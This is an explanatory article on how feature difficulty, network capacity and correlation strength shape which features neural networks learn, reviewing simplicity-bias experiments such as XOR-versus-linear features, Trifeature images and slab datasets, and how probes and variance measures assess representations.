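# How feature difficulty, model capacity and correlation strength determine which features a neural network learns

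## What makes one feature harder to learn than another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. During training, the weights are changed in small steps that each bring the network's outputs a little closer to the labels on a set of examples. With most training data, a network can get the labels right in several ways. In photographs of birds, for example, the bird's shape is related to its species, but so is the background, since most photographs of ducks have water in them. A network can score well by using the shape, the background or a mixture of the two, and we can see which it relies on only when we test it on a photograph where they don't match, such as one of a duck on a lawn.

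To study why networks learn some of these properties and neglect others, researchers have often used small artificial datasets, where they can set every property by hand. Their two recurring explanations are that some properties take more computation to extract than others and that a network has limited capacity for extracting them. On a rival account, difficulty doesn't need to be measured separately, because the network will learn whichever property correlates most strongly with the label in the training data.

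### One dataset, two rules

Each of the four training examples below has an input of three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *b* XOR *c* | label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In all four rows, the label equals both *a* and *b* XOR *c*. A network can therefore reach 100% training accuracy by copying *a* alone or by computing the XOR without using *a*. Accuracy on fresh examples from the same source doesn't show which rule the network learned either, because the two rules agree there too.

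Yet one rule is much harder to compute than the other. Copying *a* takes one connection, but computing the XOR of *b* and *c* takes an intermediate, or hidden, layer, because no weighted sum of *b* and *c* with a cut-off can produce it. If the four combinations of *b* and *c* are plotted as the corners of a square, the corners where the XOR is 1 lie on one diagonal and the corners where it is 0 lie on the other, so any straight line leaves at least one corner on the wrong side. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) experimented on a larger dataset of this design, with 32 bits and features that predict the label imperfectly.

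The training data leave out four inputs: 100, 111, 001 and 010. On each of these, *a* differs from *b* XOR *c*. If we score the networks' answers on these inputs against *a*, the copying network gets 100% and the XOR network gets 0%, even though they performed identically in training.

### Features, predictivity and use

A feature is a property of the input that a network could use to predict the label. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), an experimental comparison of two network architectures, formally defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a single number, whose sign can be compared with a label of −1 or +1. By this definition, *b* XOR *c* is a feature just as *a* is, although no single bit of the input determines its value.

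The predictivity *p* of a two-valued feature is the fraction of training examples in which it agrees with the label. Both features in the table have *p* = 1, while a feature set by a coin toss has *p* = 0.5. A feature with *p* = 0.1 is as informative as one with *p* = 0.9 because a network can reverse it, so we only need to consider values from 0.5 to 1.

If the feature and the label are both coded as −1 and +1, with the two values equally common, a predictivity of *p* corresponds to a correlation of 2*p* − 1. The product of the feature and the label is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so its average is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This average equals the correlation because each variable has mean 0 and variance 1. A predictivity of 0.9 gives a correlation of 0.8, and 0.75 gives 0.5.

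In the bird photographs, the bird is the core feature, meaning the feature that the people who set the task want the classifier to depend on. The background is a shortcut feature, which is easier to extract and predictive in the training data but unreliable elsewhere. Many papers write "spurious" for "shortcut". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the words as near-synonyms, with "spurious" more common for accidents of a poorly built dataset. Which feature counts as core depends on human purposes, so the four rows above don't determine whether it is the XOR or *a*.

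Feature use is how much the network's output depends on a feature, and measuring it requires data in which the features no longer agree. Real images come with no list of the missing feature combinations, so researchers often break the agreement one feature at a time. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replace one feature's value with the value from a randomly drawn example, leaving the rest unchanged. When *a* in the three-bit dataset is randomized this way, the copying network's accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance, while the XOR network's accuracy stays at 100%. If accuracy falls to chance when one feature is randomized and does not change when all the others are, the network depends on that feature alone.

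A network can also use a feature partially. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a network uses each feature by shuffling that feature and recording the drop in accuracy, which might be 30 points for one feature and 10 for another. When no feature is perfect, even the best possible classifier may give some weight to a weaker feature, because it can carry information that the stronger one lacks. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues therefore subtract the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier on the same data and count only the excess as bias.

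Unlike shuffling, a linear probe examines the inside of the network. Researchers freeze a network, record the activations (the numbers that one of its layers outputs) for many inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict a feature from them. The probe's accuracy is the feature's decodability, and it is meaningful only when compared with chance, which is 50% for a feature with two equally common values and about 14% for one with seven. According to *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), early probes were typically linear because more complex ones could memorise and overfit. A probe with a hidden layer can also compute *b* XOR *c* from the bare input bits, in which case researchers could learn nothing about the network from its success. Even high accuracy from a linear probe shows only that the information is present in a simple form, not that the network's output depends on it.

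### Six measures of difficulty

A feature's difficulty is how much computation, data or training a network needs to extract it from the input. Researchers have measured this in different ways.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Smallest network | the layers and units that a network must have to compute the feature |
| Untrained decodability | the accuracy of a linear probe on a network with random weights |
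| Linear pieces | the straight segments in the simplest boundary that separates the classes by that feature |
| Parity bits | the length of the bit string whose odd or even count gives the feature |
| Description length | the bits of information that a network must absorb before it predicts well from the feature |
| Examples needed | the training examples a network requires before it can use the feature |

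Hermann and Lampinen define a feature's difficulty by the smallest network that can compute it. A single linear layer is enough for their easy feature, but the XOR requires a hidden layer. They also probed untrained networks, where some features can still be decoded because a layer with random weights scrambles its input without destroying it. In AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, a linear probe on an upper layer decoded an object's colour perfectly, its shape less well and its texture least well.

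Shah and colleagues measure a feature's difficulty by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. They arrange positive and negative examples in alternating slabs along one axis. Separating two slabs takes one cut and separating five takes four, so the experimenter can raise the difficulty one cut at a time.

Paren uses parities. A *k*-parity feature indicates whether an odd or even number of *k* chosen bits are 1, and XOR is the case *k* = 2. The network has to learn from examples which bits matter. In Paren's datasets, half of the bits in each string matter and the other half are noise, so there are 70 possible sets of relevant bits for an 8-bit string and 12,870 for a 16-bit string.

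Description length comes from the theory of data compression, and Marty and colleagues estimate it by watching a network learn. They shuffle every feature but one, so that only that one can help. Then the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the network on the examples so far and have it predict the next label.
2. Record −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct label. A guess at even odds costs 1 bit and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing.
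3. Subtract the cost of the same label under the fully trained network.
4. Add the example to the training set, retrain, and repeat.

The description length is the sum of these differences. If a network guesses at even odds on its first 100 labels and predicts the rest perfectly, the total is 100 bits. In practice, Marty and colleagues retrain only at certain dataset sizes, since retraining after every example would take too much computation. Although the estimate is based on compression theory, it is close to a weighted count of the examples needed. It also depends on both the feature and the network, because a network that has already learned part of what it needs from earlier training requires fewer additional bits.

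The choice of difficulty measure can matter because most experiments in this field use carefully constructed functions, on which the measures can give different results. Paren expects the existing measures to be highly correlated in practice "outside of carefully constructed functions", which is probably true for photographs.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) object that different works define an easy feature in drastically different ways, and they judge difficulty by how training proceeds. They compare parities with staircase functions. If each bit is coded as −1 or +1, a parity is a product of bits. A staircase function on *d* bits is the sum *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + … + *x*₁*x*₂⋯*x*_d, and its sign gives the feature. A network can learn *x*₁ first, which alone predicts the label better than chance, and each term then helps it learn the next. A parity has only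 the final product, so the network has no simpler terms to learn first. Both functions depend on the same number of bits, so counting bits would rate them equally difficult, but the computation needed to learn them grows exponentially with *d* for the parity and only polynomially for the staircase.

For parities, the size of the smallest network that can compute the feature is also a poor guide to the number of examples needed to learn it. A network can compute the parity of *d* known bits with *d* hidden units, each of which switches on at a different count of 1s, and an output that adds them up with alternating signs. The required network grows in proportion to *d*, but the number of bit combinations that training has to tell apart grows exponentially, so a long parity can be very hard to learn even if a small network can compute it.

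A feature's size in the input causes a different kind of disagreement. Suppose two features can each be separated by a single straight cut, but one appears in the input at ten times the scale of the other. Both require the same number of linear pieces and the same minimum network size, yet a network may learn the larger one more readily. Hermann and colleagues use the term availability for how easily a network can extract and use a feature, including the effects of size. Their formal definition combines the feature's scale with the number of nonlinear layers that hide it. In a photograph, a background that fills most of the frame has a size advantage over the bird, regardless of which is harder to recognise.

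"Simplicity bias" is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features or functions when these fit the data well enough. A claim that networks have this bias is vague unless it specifies how simplicity is measured.

### Two kinds of capacity

Difficulty describes the feature; capacity describes the network, and the word covers two things.

Computational capacity is the range of functions that a network of a given width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers) can both compute and find in training. A network made only of linear layers cannot compute XOR, however large it is, because a chain of linear functions is linear. With a nonlinear step between the layers, two hidden units are enough. Hermann and Lampinen sketch two solutions. One has a unit for "both bits are 1" and a unit for "at least one bit is 1", and the other has a unit for each of the two combinations that make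 the XOR true. Capacity also depends on training because gradient-based training may never find weights that compute the parity of many bits, even when such weights exist.

The representational capacity for a feature is the share of a layer's dimensions available to it. A layer with 64 units outputs 64 numbers, and later layers receive information about the input only through those numbers. When a layer carries more features than it has dimensions, the features must overlap.

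A network's capacity includes both how many features it has room to represent and which features it can compute. A linear network cannot compute XOR, even if it is a thousand units wide and has plenty of room. A nonlinear network with two hidden units can compute XOR, but then has little room for anything else. Extra width increases both kinds of capacity, so an experiment that varies only width cannot show which one caused a change in the features learned. Extra depth increases what the network can compute without widening any layer.

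### Three readings of correlation strength

According to the correlation-strength view, how strongly a feature correlates with the label in the training data predicts whether a network learns it, so there is no need to measure difficulty separately. The view is appealing because correlation can be computed from the data before any training, while there are at least six measures of difficulty, which do not always agree. But "strength" can mean at least three things.

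On the agreement reading, a feature's difficulty depends only on its correlation with the label, 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the two match. The form of the feature in the input and the type of network don't matter. In the three-bit dataset, *a* and (*b* XOR *c*) both have a correlation of 1, so this view gives no reason to expect a network to favour either. If networks consistently favoured one of two features with equal *p*, that would be evidence against the view.

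The covariance reading is based on the input values the network receives. Covariance measures how far an input value and the label move together, and unlike correlation it grows with the size of the values. If a balanced feature appears in the input as −*A* or +*A*, its covariance with a −1/+1 label is *A*(2*p* − 1). For example, a core feature with *p* = 0.9 and amplitude 1 has higher agreement with the label than a shortcut with *p* = 0.75 and amplitude 2 (0.8 against 0.5), but lower covariance (0.8 against 1.0). Neither bit of the XOR feature has any covariance with the label, because in the four training rows *b* and *c* are each 1 in half the examples of each class. Covariance therefore already includes much of what the agreement reading would have to call difficulty or availability.

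*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) takes a related approach, giving every feature a "strength" that helps determine which features dominate the solution. As restated in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the definition starts from a matrix that approximates how the network's outputs depend on its weights at the start of training. Factoring this matrix yields a set of features, the degree to which each appears in each example, and a strength for each feature. Hermann and colleagues object that strength confounds predictivity with availability. This is a serious drawback for testing whether difficulty matters in its own right, but may not be a problem for predicting which features will dominate.

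On the fitted reading, a feature's strength is estimated from the results of training. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes how to do this for language models. For example, a classifier is trained to tell Spanish code from English prose, which it can do using either the language or whether the text is code. It is then tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features disagree, to measure how strongly its answers favour one feature over the other. After many such comparisons, one number is fitted to each feature so that the difference between two numbers predicts the margin between those features, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game.

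In each of these basic contests, both features match the label perfectly in training. Their correlations, read as agreement with the label, all equal 1, so the ratings must differ for some other reason. The ratings already include whatever difficulty or availability contributed to the outcomes. It would therefore be circular to say that a classifier learned language over code because language has the higher rating, if that contest was used to fit the ratings. The ratings add information only about pairs of features that the fit left out.

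## Will a network pass over a more predictive feature for an easier one?

A network does not always favor a feature that matches the label in 90% of training examples over one that matches it in 80%. Two June 2020 studies, both presented at NeurIPS that year, found cases where networks favored the less predictive feature, which was also easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen mostly measured which features a probe could read from a network's activations, while Shah and colleagues measured which features the network's output depended on.

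### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen generated their Trifeature images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each image shows one shape, rotated by up to 45 degrees, placed at random in the frame and filled with one texture and one colour. There are 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images, and the experimenters could set how strongly any two features were correlated. They also used Navon images, in which small copies of one letter form the outline of a different, larger letter. The large letter is the shape and the small letters are the texture.

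They trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify images by one feature, the target. The training images included seven of the ten values of each Trifeature property, and the validation images used values of the non-target properties that were left out of training. A network trained on colour, for example, had to classify the colours of shapes that were not in the training images.

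Linear probes on a network's upper layers measured which features it represented. The probes were trained on images in which the features varied independently, because if shape and colour had been correlated, a probe could have scored well on shape by using colour. The baseline was how well probes could decode each feature from a network with random weights. A feature is enhanced if training raises its decodability above this baseline and suppressed if training lowers it below.

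Even before the networks were trained, probes could decode every feature at better than chance, and the order was the same for ResNet-50 as that already given for AlexNet (colour, then shape, then texture). On the Navon images, where chance is 4.3%, probes decoded shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with only about 25% accuracy for ResNet-50.

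Training enhanced the target feature wherever there was room for improvement. It partly suppressed the irrelevant features, but they could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy.

In the next experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. In both architectures, colour was much more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was more decodable than texture. This is the same order as in the untrained networks. Because the paired features were equally correlated with the label, the consistent difference between them counts against the agreement reading.

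The feature that the network favoured less sometimes became harder to decode after training, even though it predicted every label. When colour was also predictive, this happened to shape in two of AlexNet's upper layers and in ResNet-50. When texture was paired with shape, it happened to texture in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

Hermann and Lampinen then kept one feature perfectly predictive and varied how often a second feature matched it, from 0.1, which they treat as no correlation, to 0.9. At 0.5, for example, half of the triangles might be red and the rest other colours at random. Training suppressed the second feature by about the same amount until the correlation was very high, and slightly enhanced it only at 0.9. They had expected the feature to become more decodable as the correlation rose.

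This nearly flat curve is weaker evidence against the correlation-strength view than it may seem. When one feature already predicts every label, a second feature adds no information, however strongly it correlates with the label, so a network that weighted its features perfectly could ignore it. The result does rule out the simple view that a feature's decodability rises steadily with its own correlation with the label, regardless of what other features the data contains.

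### A linear feature against an XOR

The Binary Features experiment is a more direct test because neither feature is perfect and the harder one is more predictive. Hermann and Lampinen built and used the data as follows:

1. Give half of the examples the label 1 and the other half the label 0.
2. For the first 16 bits of each input, keep the label with probability *p* and flip it otherwise. Then draw a random 16-bit string whose linear feature has the resulting value.
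3. Do the same for the last 16 bits, with *p* fixed at 0.9. Here the feature is the XOR of two of the bits, and the other 14 are noise.
4. Train a five-layer network on 256 of these 32-bit inputs.
5. Measure the use of each feature on fresh data in which the other feature no longer predicts the label.

The experiment was repeated with the linear feature's *p* set to values from 0.5 to 1, with five runs for each value. When the linear feature was only weakly predictive, the network relied on the XOR. As *p* rose, the network relied more on the linear feature and less on the XOR, and it switched to favouring the linear feature before the two were equally predictive. At *p* = 0.8, it already favoured the linear feature, whose correlation with the label was 0.6, over the XOR, whose correlation was 0.8.

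That preference lowers accuracy even on fresh data from the same source. A classifier that always followed the XOR would be right 90% of the time, against 80% for one that always followed the linear feature. The two features err independently, so only the XOR is right on 18% of examples (0.9 × 0.2) and only the linear feature is right on 8% (0.8 × 0.1). When they disagree, the XOR is therefore right more than two-thirds of the time.

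Difficulty alone can't explain the results either, because the network did not always rely most on the easiest feature that was better than chance. In runs where the linear feature had a predictivity of 0.65, the network learned it first. Before training, a probe could decode the linear feature with about 75% accuracy but could not decode the XOR at all. Use of the linear feature rose sharply in the early steps, then declined as the network learned the XOR, although it never fell to chance. Accuracy on the XOR test remained below 80%, so even in these runs the network did not make full use of the more predictive feature.

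The probe results were similar. Probes could decode the linear feature from the last hidden layer fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but could decode the XOR reliably only when the network was using it. A probe with its own hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better.

Some information about the XOR's inputs remained, because a linear probe could still recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy. But if a probe recovers two bits with 80% accuracy each and the errors are independent, the XOR computed from them is correct only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

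The 256 training examples were enough to identify the XOR. The 16 bits form 120 possible pairs. The correct pair's XOR matches the label in about 230 of the 256 examples, while a wrong pair's matches in about 128. A program that checked every pair would easily find the right one, but the network had trouble because gradient descent does not search this way.

More data can change which feature a network learns. In the 2026 parity experiments, Paren found that both architectures learned to use the best available feature when they had at least 80,000 training examples. Marty and colleagues likewise predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows. The preference at 0.8 therefore applies to a small training set, and 0.8 shouldn't be treated as a fixed switching point.

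### Hard features vary more between runs

Hermann and Lampinen also compared the representations of separately trained networks. For each layer, they made a table of how much the activations differed between every pair of inputs, then correlated the tables from two networks. A high correlation means that the same pairs of inputs are close together or far apart in both networks.

Pairs of networks trained on texture, the hardest Trifeature property, were less alike than pairs of untrained networks. Their average similarity was 0.408, compared with 0.619 for untrained pairs and 0.624 for pairs trained on shape. Two networks trained on different tasks were even less similar than two trained on texture, and each resembled an untrained network more than it resembled the other.

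A small example in the supplementary material for *What shapes feature representations?* suggests why. It compares the two XOR networks described earlier. The network with a "both" unit and an "at least one" unit produces identical activations for 01 and 10, and its activations for 00 and 11 are the furthest apart. The network with a unit for each true combination produces identical activations for 00 and 11, and its activations for 01 and 10 are the furthest apart. Both networks get every answer right, but the distances between activations in one have a correlation of −0.8 with those in the other. A linear feature allows fewer such different solutions.

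A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned different features. A high score can also mislead. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both the linear feature and the XOR. Its representations closely resembled those of a network trained only with a perfectly predictive linear feature, because the easier linear feature dominated the comparison even though the first network had also learned the XOR.

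### Relying on the simplest feature alone

Shah and colleagues tested for a more extreme outcome, in which a network ignores every feature except the simplest. Most of their synthetic inputs have 50 coordinates. In a linear coordinate, positive and negative examples lie on opposite sides of zero. Slab coordinates, described earlier, have five or seven alternating slabs. They also made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, using the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets respectively. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck.

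Researchers randomized either the simplest feature or all of the others, then measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. They scored the ranking by AUC, which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC with simplest randomized | AUC with others randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate | 49 5-slab coordinates | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
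| One 5-slab coordinate | 49 7-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The synthetic results cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the image results cover four standard vision architectures. In each case, scrambling the simplest feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while scrambling all the other features had no effect. Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one.

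The networks had enough capacity to learn the harder features that they did not learn when an easier one was available. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the slabs with the same number of examples. The vision network GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs alone.

Covariance with the label doesn't explain all of the slab results. A slab coordinate is symmetric around zero, so its average is the same in both classes and its covariance with the label is zero. A linear coordinate has positive covariance, which could explain why the networks preferred it, regardless of difficulty. But when the networks could use either one 5-slab or many 7-slabs, every coordinate had zero covariance with the label, and they still relied on the 5-slab, which needs fewer cuts. Shah and colleagues had also equalized the variance of the two classes,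 so a difference in spread can't explain that preference.

The networks still relied on the simplest feature with each of three common optimizers, four activation functions, and two standard forms of regularization, and with initial weights scaled from a tenth to ten times their usual size. The only change that helped was starting from weights that already used the complex features. A network that began by classifying by 7-slabs kept some of that reliance after further training with a linear coordinate, but it also came to use the linear coordinate.

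Shah and colleagues proved, for a simplified dataset, that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely on the easier feature. The input has one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and *d* − 2 coordinates of noise. Each early training step adds almost the same amount to a hidden unit's weight on the linear coordinate, while its weight on the slab coordinate barely changes. After a fixed number of steps, the linear weight is larger by a factor of roughly √*d*, and the test error is already close to zero. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if training continues indefinitely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

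In these experiments, the network could rely on the easier feature without losing accuracy on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear coordinate less predictive. For 10% of examples, it fell in a middle band where it carried no information about the label, so the best threshold on it was 95% accurate. Each of the other 49 coordinates was a 7-slab that predicted the label perfectly.

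They trained networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples, tuning learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Test accuracy was 94.0–94.9%, and it fell to 50% when they randomized the linear coordinate. When trained on data without that coordinate, the same networks reached about 100%. Training accuracy was 98.4–99.9%, well above the 95% that the linear coordinate allows, so the networks had individually fitted most of the examples where that coordinate is uninformative instead of using any of the 49 perfect features. This is stronger evidence than the 256-example XOR experiment, because it showed that the networks could learn the harder features from the data provided.

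### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps if they make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on a noisier version of the same data, in which the linear coordinate alone could predict the label with only 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member relied on that coordinate and failed on the same examples.

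When all the coordinates were 5-slabs, different networks learned different ones by chance. Individual networks again scored about 75%, this time because they overfitted to too few examples. Ensembles of five and ten networks improved on this by about 15% and 20%. Averaging can combine equally simple features that different networks have learned, but it can't add a complex feature that none of them has learned.

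Adversarial training slightly alters each training input in the direction that most increases the network's error, so that the network learns to withstand such changes. This should encourage the network to use many features, since an attacker would then have to disturb all of them. Shah and colleagues tested this with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab coordinates. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand changes of size up to about 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that used only the 5-slabs.

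Networks with 1,000 units per layer reached 100% accuracy against changes of up to 0.25, using only the 5-slabs. At 0.30 and above, where they would have needed the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. Doubling the width did not help. The networks combined more of the simple features but never used the complex ones.

On the digit-and-photograph images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 98–99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs, but the table they cite lists accuracy of about 50% with the photographs randomized, which would mean that the networks depended on them. The column is probably mislabelled, because it lists a similar figure for ordinary training, where their other results show no dependence on the photographs. The synthetic experiment is therefore safer evidence on adversarial training.

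### When the simple feature is not perfect

Later work confirmed the bias on these images but qualified the claim that it is total. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on the same kind of two-part image and varied how often the digit matched the label. When it always matched, accuracy was 0% on test images whose digit and photograph indicated different labels. When it matched 99% or 95% of the time, the networks learned the photographs well, even though the digit remained far easier. In the original experiments, the digit alone was enough to classify every training image correctly.

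*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the test to ten classes and found that the network still relied mainly on the digits, with a bias towards them even when the match was imperfect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the two-class images and reported that networks do learn features from the photographs, if features are defined as the top ranks in a spectral analysis. This result concerns what a network has learned internally, so it can be true even if the output doesn't depend on the photograph.

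### Were the results predictable?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper argued that the findings were "all predictable and expected". A program can identify colour from pixel values, but identifying shape requires allowing for rotation and position, and identifying texture requires statistics over a whole pattern. On this argument, the experiments only reproduced an order of difficulty already known from computer vision. The reviewer also complained that the design never held difficulty constant, so nobody could tell what networks would do with equally difficult features that differed in correlation.

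They replied that they aimed to test what networks represent when any set of features predicts the label to different degrees, and that difficulty alone did not determine the outcome. The Binary Features experiment supports this. Difficulty there was fixed by a definition that didn't depend on the results, and the network switched from the XOR feature to the linear one as predictivity changed. The Trifeature results support it much less, because changing the correlation had almost no effect over most of the range.

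The objection does not support the correlation-strength view. Both features had a correlation of 1 with the label, so if a reviewer could predict from difficulty which one the network would favour, difficulty carried information that correlation did not. It is fair to criticise the image experiments for not showing which aspect of difficulty mattered, since colour, shape and texture differ in scale and fineness of detail as well as in the computation they require. Another reviewer noted that the preference for shape over texture seemed to contradict earlier findings on more realistic images, where networks favoured texture. The order may therefore be specific to these images.

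A third reviewer was mostly satisfied but asked for the missing condition, in which two features are equally easy and only their predictivity and correlation vary. Later experiments separated the factors more cleanly. Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability independently in 2023 and confirmed that availability can outweigh predictivity. Qiu and colleagues found in 2024 that relative complexity and correlation strength both affect how far a network learns the core and spurious features.

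## Does a probe show which features a network has learned?

Probing a network's activations and scrambling its inputs, the two measurements used in the 2020 studies, can give different results about which features the network has learned. In the Binary Features experiment, for example, probes could decode the linear feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label. Neither measurement shows how much of a layer's activity a feature accounts for, although many methods of studying networks depend on this.

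### Readable, large and used

Suppose a layer has three units, each carrying one balanced two-valued feature. The first unit outputs 10 or −10, the second 3 or −3, and the third 1 or −1. The next layer takes input only from the second and third units.

A linear probe can read all three features with 100% accuracy. The units' variances (average squared distance from the mean) are 100, 9 and 1, so the features account for 91%, 8% and 1% of the layer's total variance. The feature that accounts for 91% has no effect on the output.

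A probe predicts the feature from the activations, while the share of variance comes from predicting the activations from the feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, calculate this share with a linear regression. Let φ(x) be the layer's activations for an input x, measured from their average, let f(x) be the feature's value, and let W be the fitted weights. Then the share is

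R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(x)‖²).

The numerator is the variation that remains once the feature's value is known. The researchers fit W on one set of inputs and calculate R² on another, so a feature that explains nothing can score slightly below zero.

Other work has distinguished between whether a property can be decoded from a trained system and whether the system uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites two studies from 2021. In one, language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require. In the other, a probe's accuracy at decoding a property did not necessarily track how much that property mattered to the model's behaviour.

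### Two features learned equally well

In most experiments on simplicity bias, several features can be used to predict the same label, so a network may represent a feature weakly because it doesn't need it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann avoided this by training a network to report two statistically independent features, each of which affects only its own output.

The basic network has four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and receives a string of random bits. The easy feature is the value of one bit, which is repeated across four input positions in most runs. The hard feature is the parity of four other bits. After training on 4,096 examples, the network output both features with perfect accuracy on new examples.

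*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, nevertheless reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only around 5%. Correlation strength, if measured as agreement, doesn't explain this tenfold difference, because both features agree perfectly with their own labels. It might if measured as covariance, because the easy bit covaries with its label and none of the four parity bits does on its own.

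The network learned the easy feature almost at once. A probe could read this feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. But the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew especially fast while accuracy on the hard feature, a parity, was improving. Learning the hard feature therefore made the easy one more dominant. Many of the units that came to encode the parity had first encoded the easy feature, and most of them continued to vary more with the easy feature.

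### Learning order and the many forms of a parity

The easy feature might dominate only because the network learns it first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the parity alone until they had learned it, then added the easy feature. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance than the parity.

The researchers also tested whether the network represented the parity in pieces. A network can build a nonlinear feature from different intermediate steps, which leave different patterns of activity, as in the two XOR networks described earlier. They therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four bits, rather than by the parity alone.

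| Training | Hard feature measured by its parity | Hard feature measured by all 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Easy feature ahead by less | No gap, or hard feature slightly ahead |

Learning order and the variety of possible representations together account for most of the difference. However, the right-hand column overstates how much variance the hard feature explains, because it includes activity unrelated to computing a parity. Even in an untrained network, the 16 combinations explained more variance than the easy feature did.

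### Prevalence, position and architecture

How often a feature is present also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One easy and one hard feature were each present in 50% of examples, and the other two were each present in 10%. The networks output all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. The researchers suggest that common features receive more training updates, so the networks learn them earlier.

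Some of this effect comes from how often each feature occurs. If a feature's presence shifts the activations by a fixed amount *d*, and the feature is present in a fraction *q* of examples, it contributes a variance of *q*(1 − *q*)*d*². This is 0.25*d*² for the common feature and 0.09*d*² for the rare one, so the rare feature would contribute only 36% as much variance even if the network represented both with shifts of the same size.

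Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on 128 datasets in which the model had to report, in random order, eight features of a string of letters. The transformers had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time. Just before each answer, simpler features explained more of the decoder's variance, and so did features reported earlier in the sequence. In the encoder, output position had little effect, and features that depended on more letters tended to explain more of the variance.

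The feature that explains the most variance can differ between parts of one model. For strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, while the type of the first bracket, a much simpler feature, explained the most near the output. A researcher who looked only at the encoder would get the impression that the model favours the more complex feature.

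The feature that image networks favoured depended on their architecture. Ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, but ResNets favoured shape, even though both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Reducing the labels to two values weakened the ResNets' preference for shape. When the researchers also added two irrelevant objects to each image, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead.

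For the networks trained on bits, deeper versions had larger gaps between the easy and hard features, while width had little effect. Smaller initial weights also widened the gap somewhat. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, all the optimizers gave similar results. With moderate dropout, Adam and several other optimizers ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature, but stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad did not. Even with Adam, the easy feature dominated earlier in training, when accuracy on the hard one had reached 90–95%. Large models rarely train to full convergence, so Lampinen and colleagues expect them to resemble this earlier stage.

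### Four features in one network

Real networks learn far more than two features. To get closer to that case, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features at a time, drawn at random from five levels of difficulty, across 128 datasets. When more of the four features were linear, the others explained less variance. When hard features replaced easy ones, the remaining simpler features explained a larger share of the variance. Features of middling difficulty, such as XOR, increased the share explained by simpler features and reduced the share explained by features at least as complex as themselves.

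A feature's share of the variance can fall without its representation getting weaker. If a feature contributes 5 of 100 units of variance and a new easy feature adds 50, the first feature's share falls from 5% to 3.3%, even though it still contributes 5 units. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the shrinking of hard features from the growth of easy ones in this experiment, though their two-feature learning curves show signs of both.

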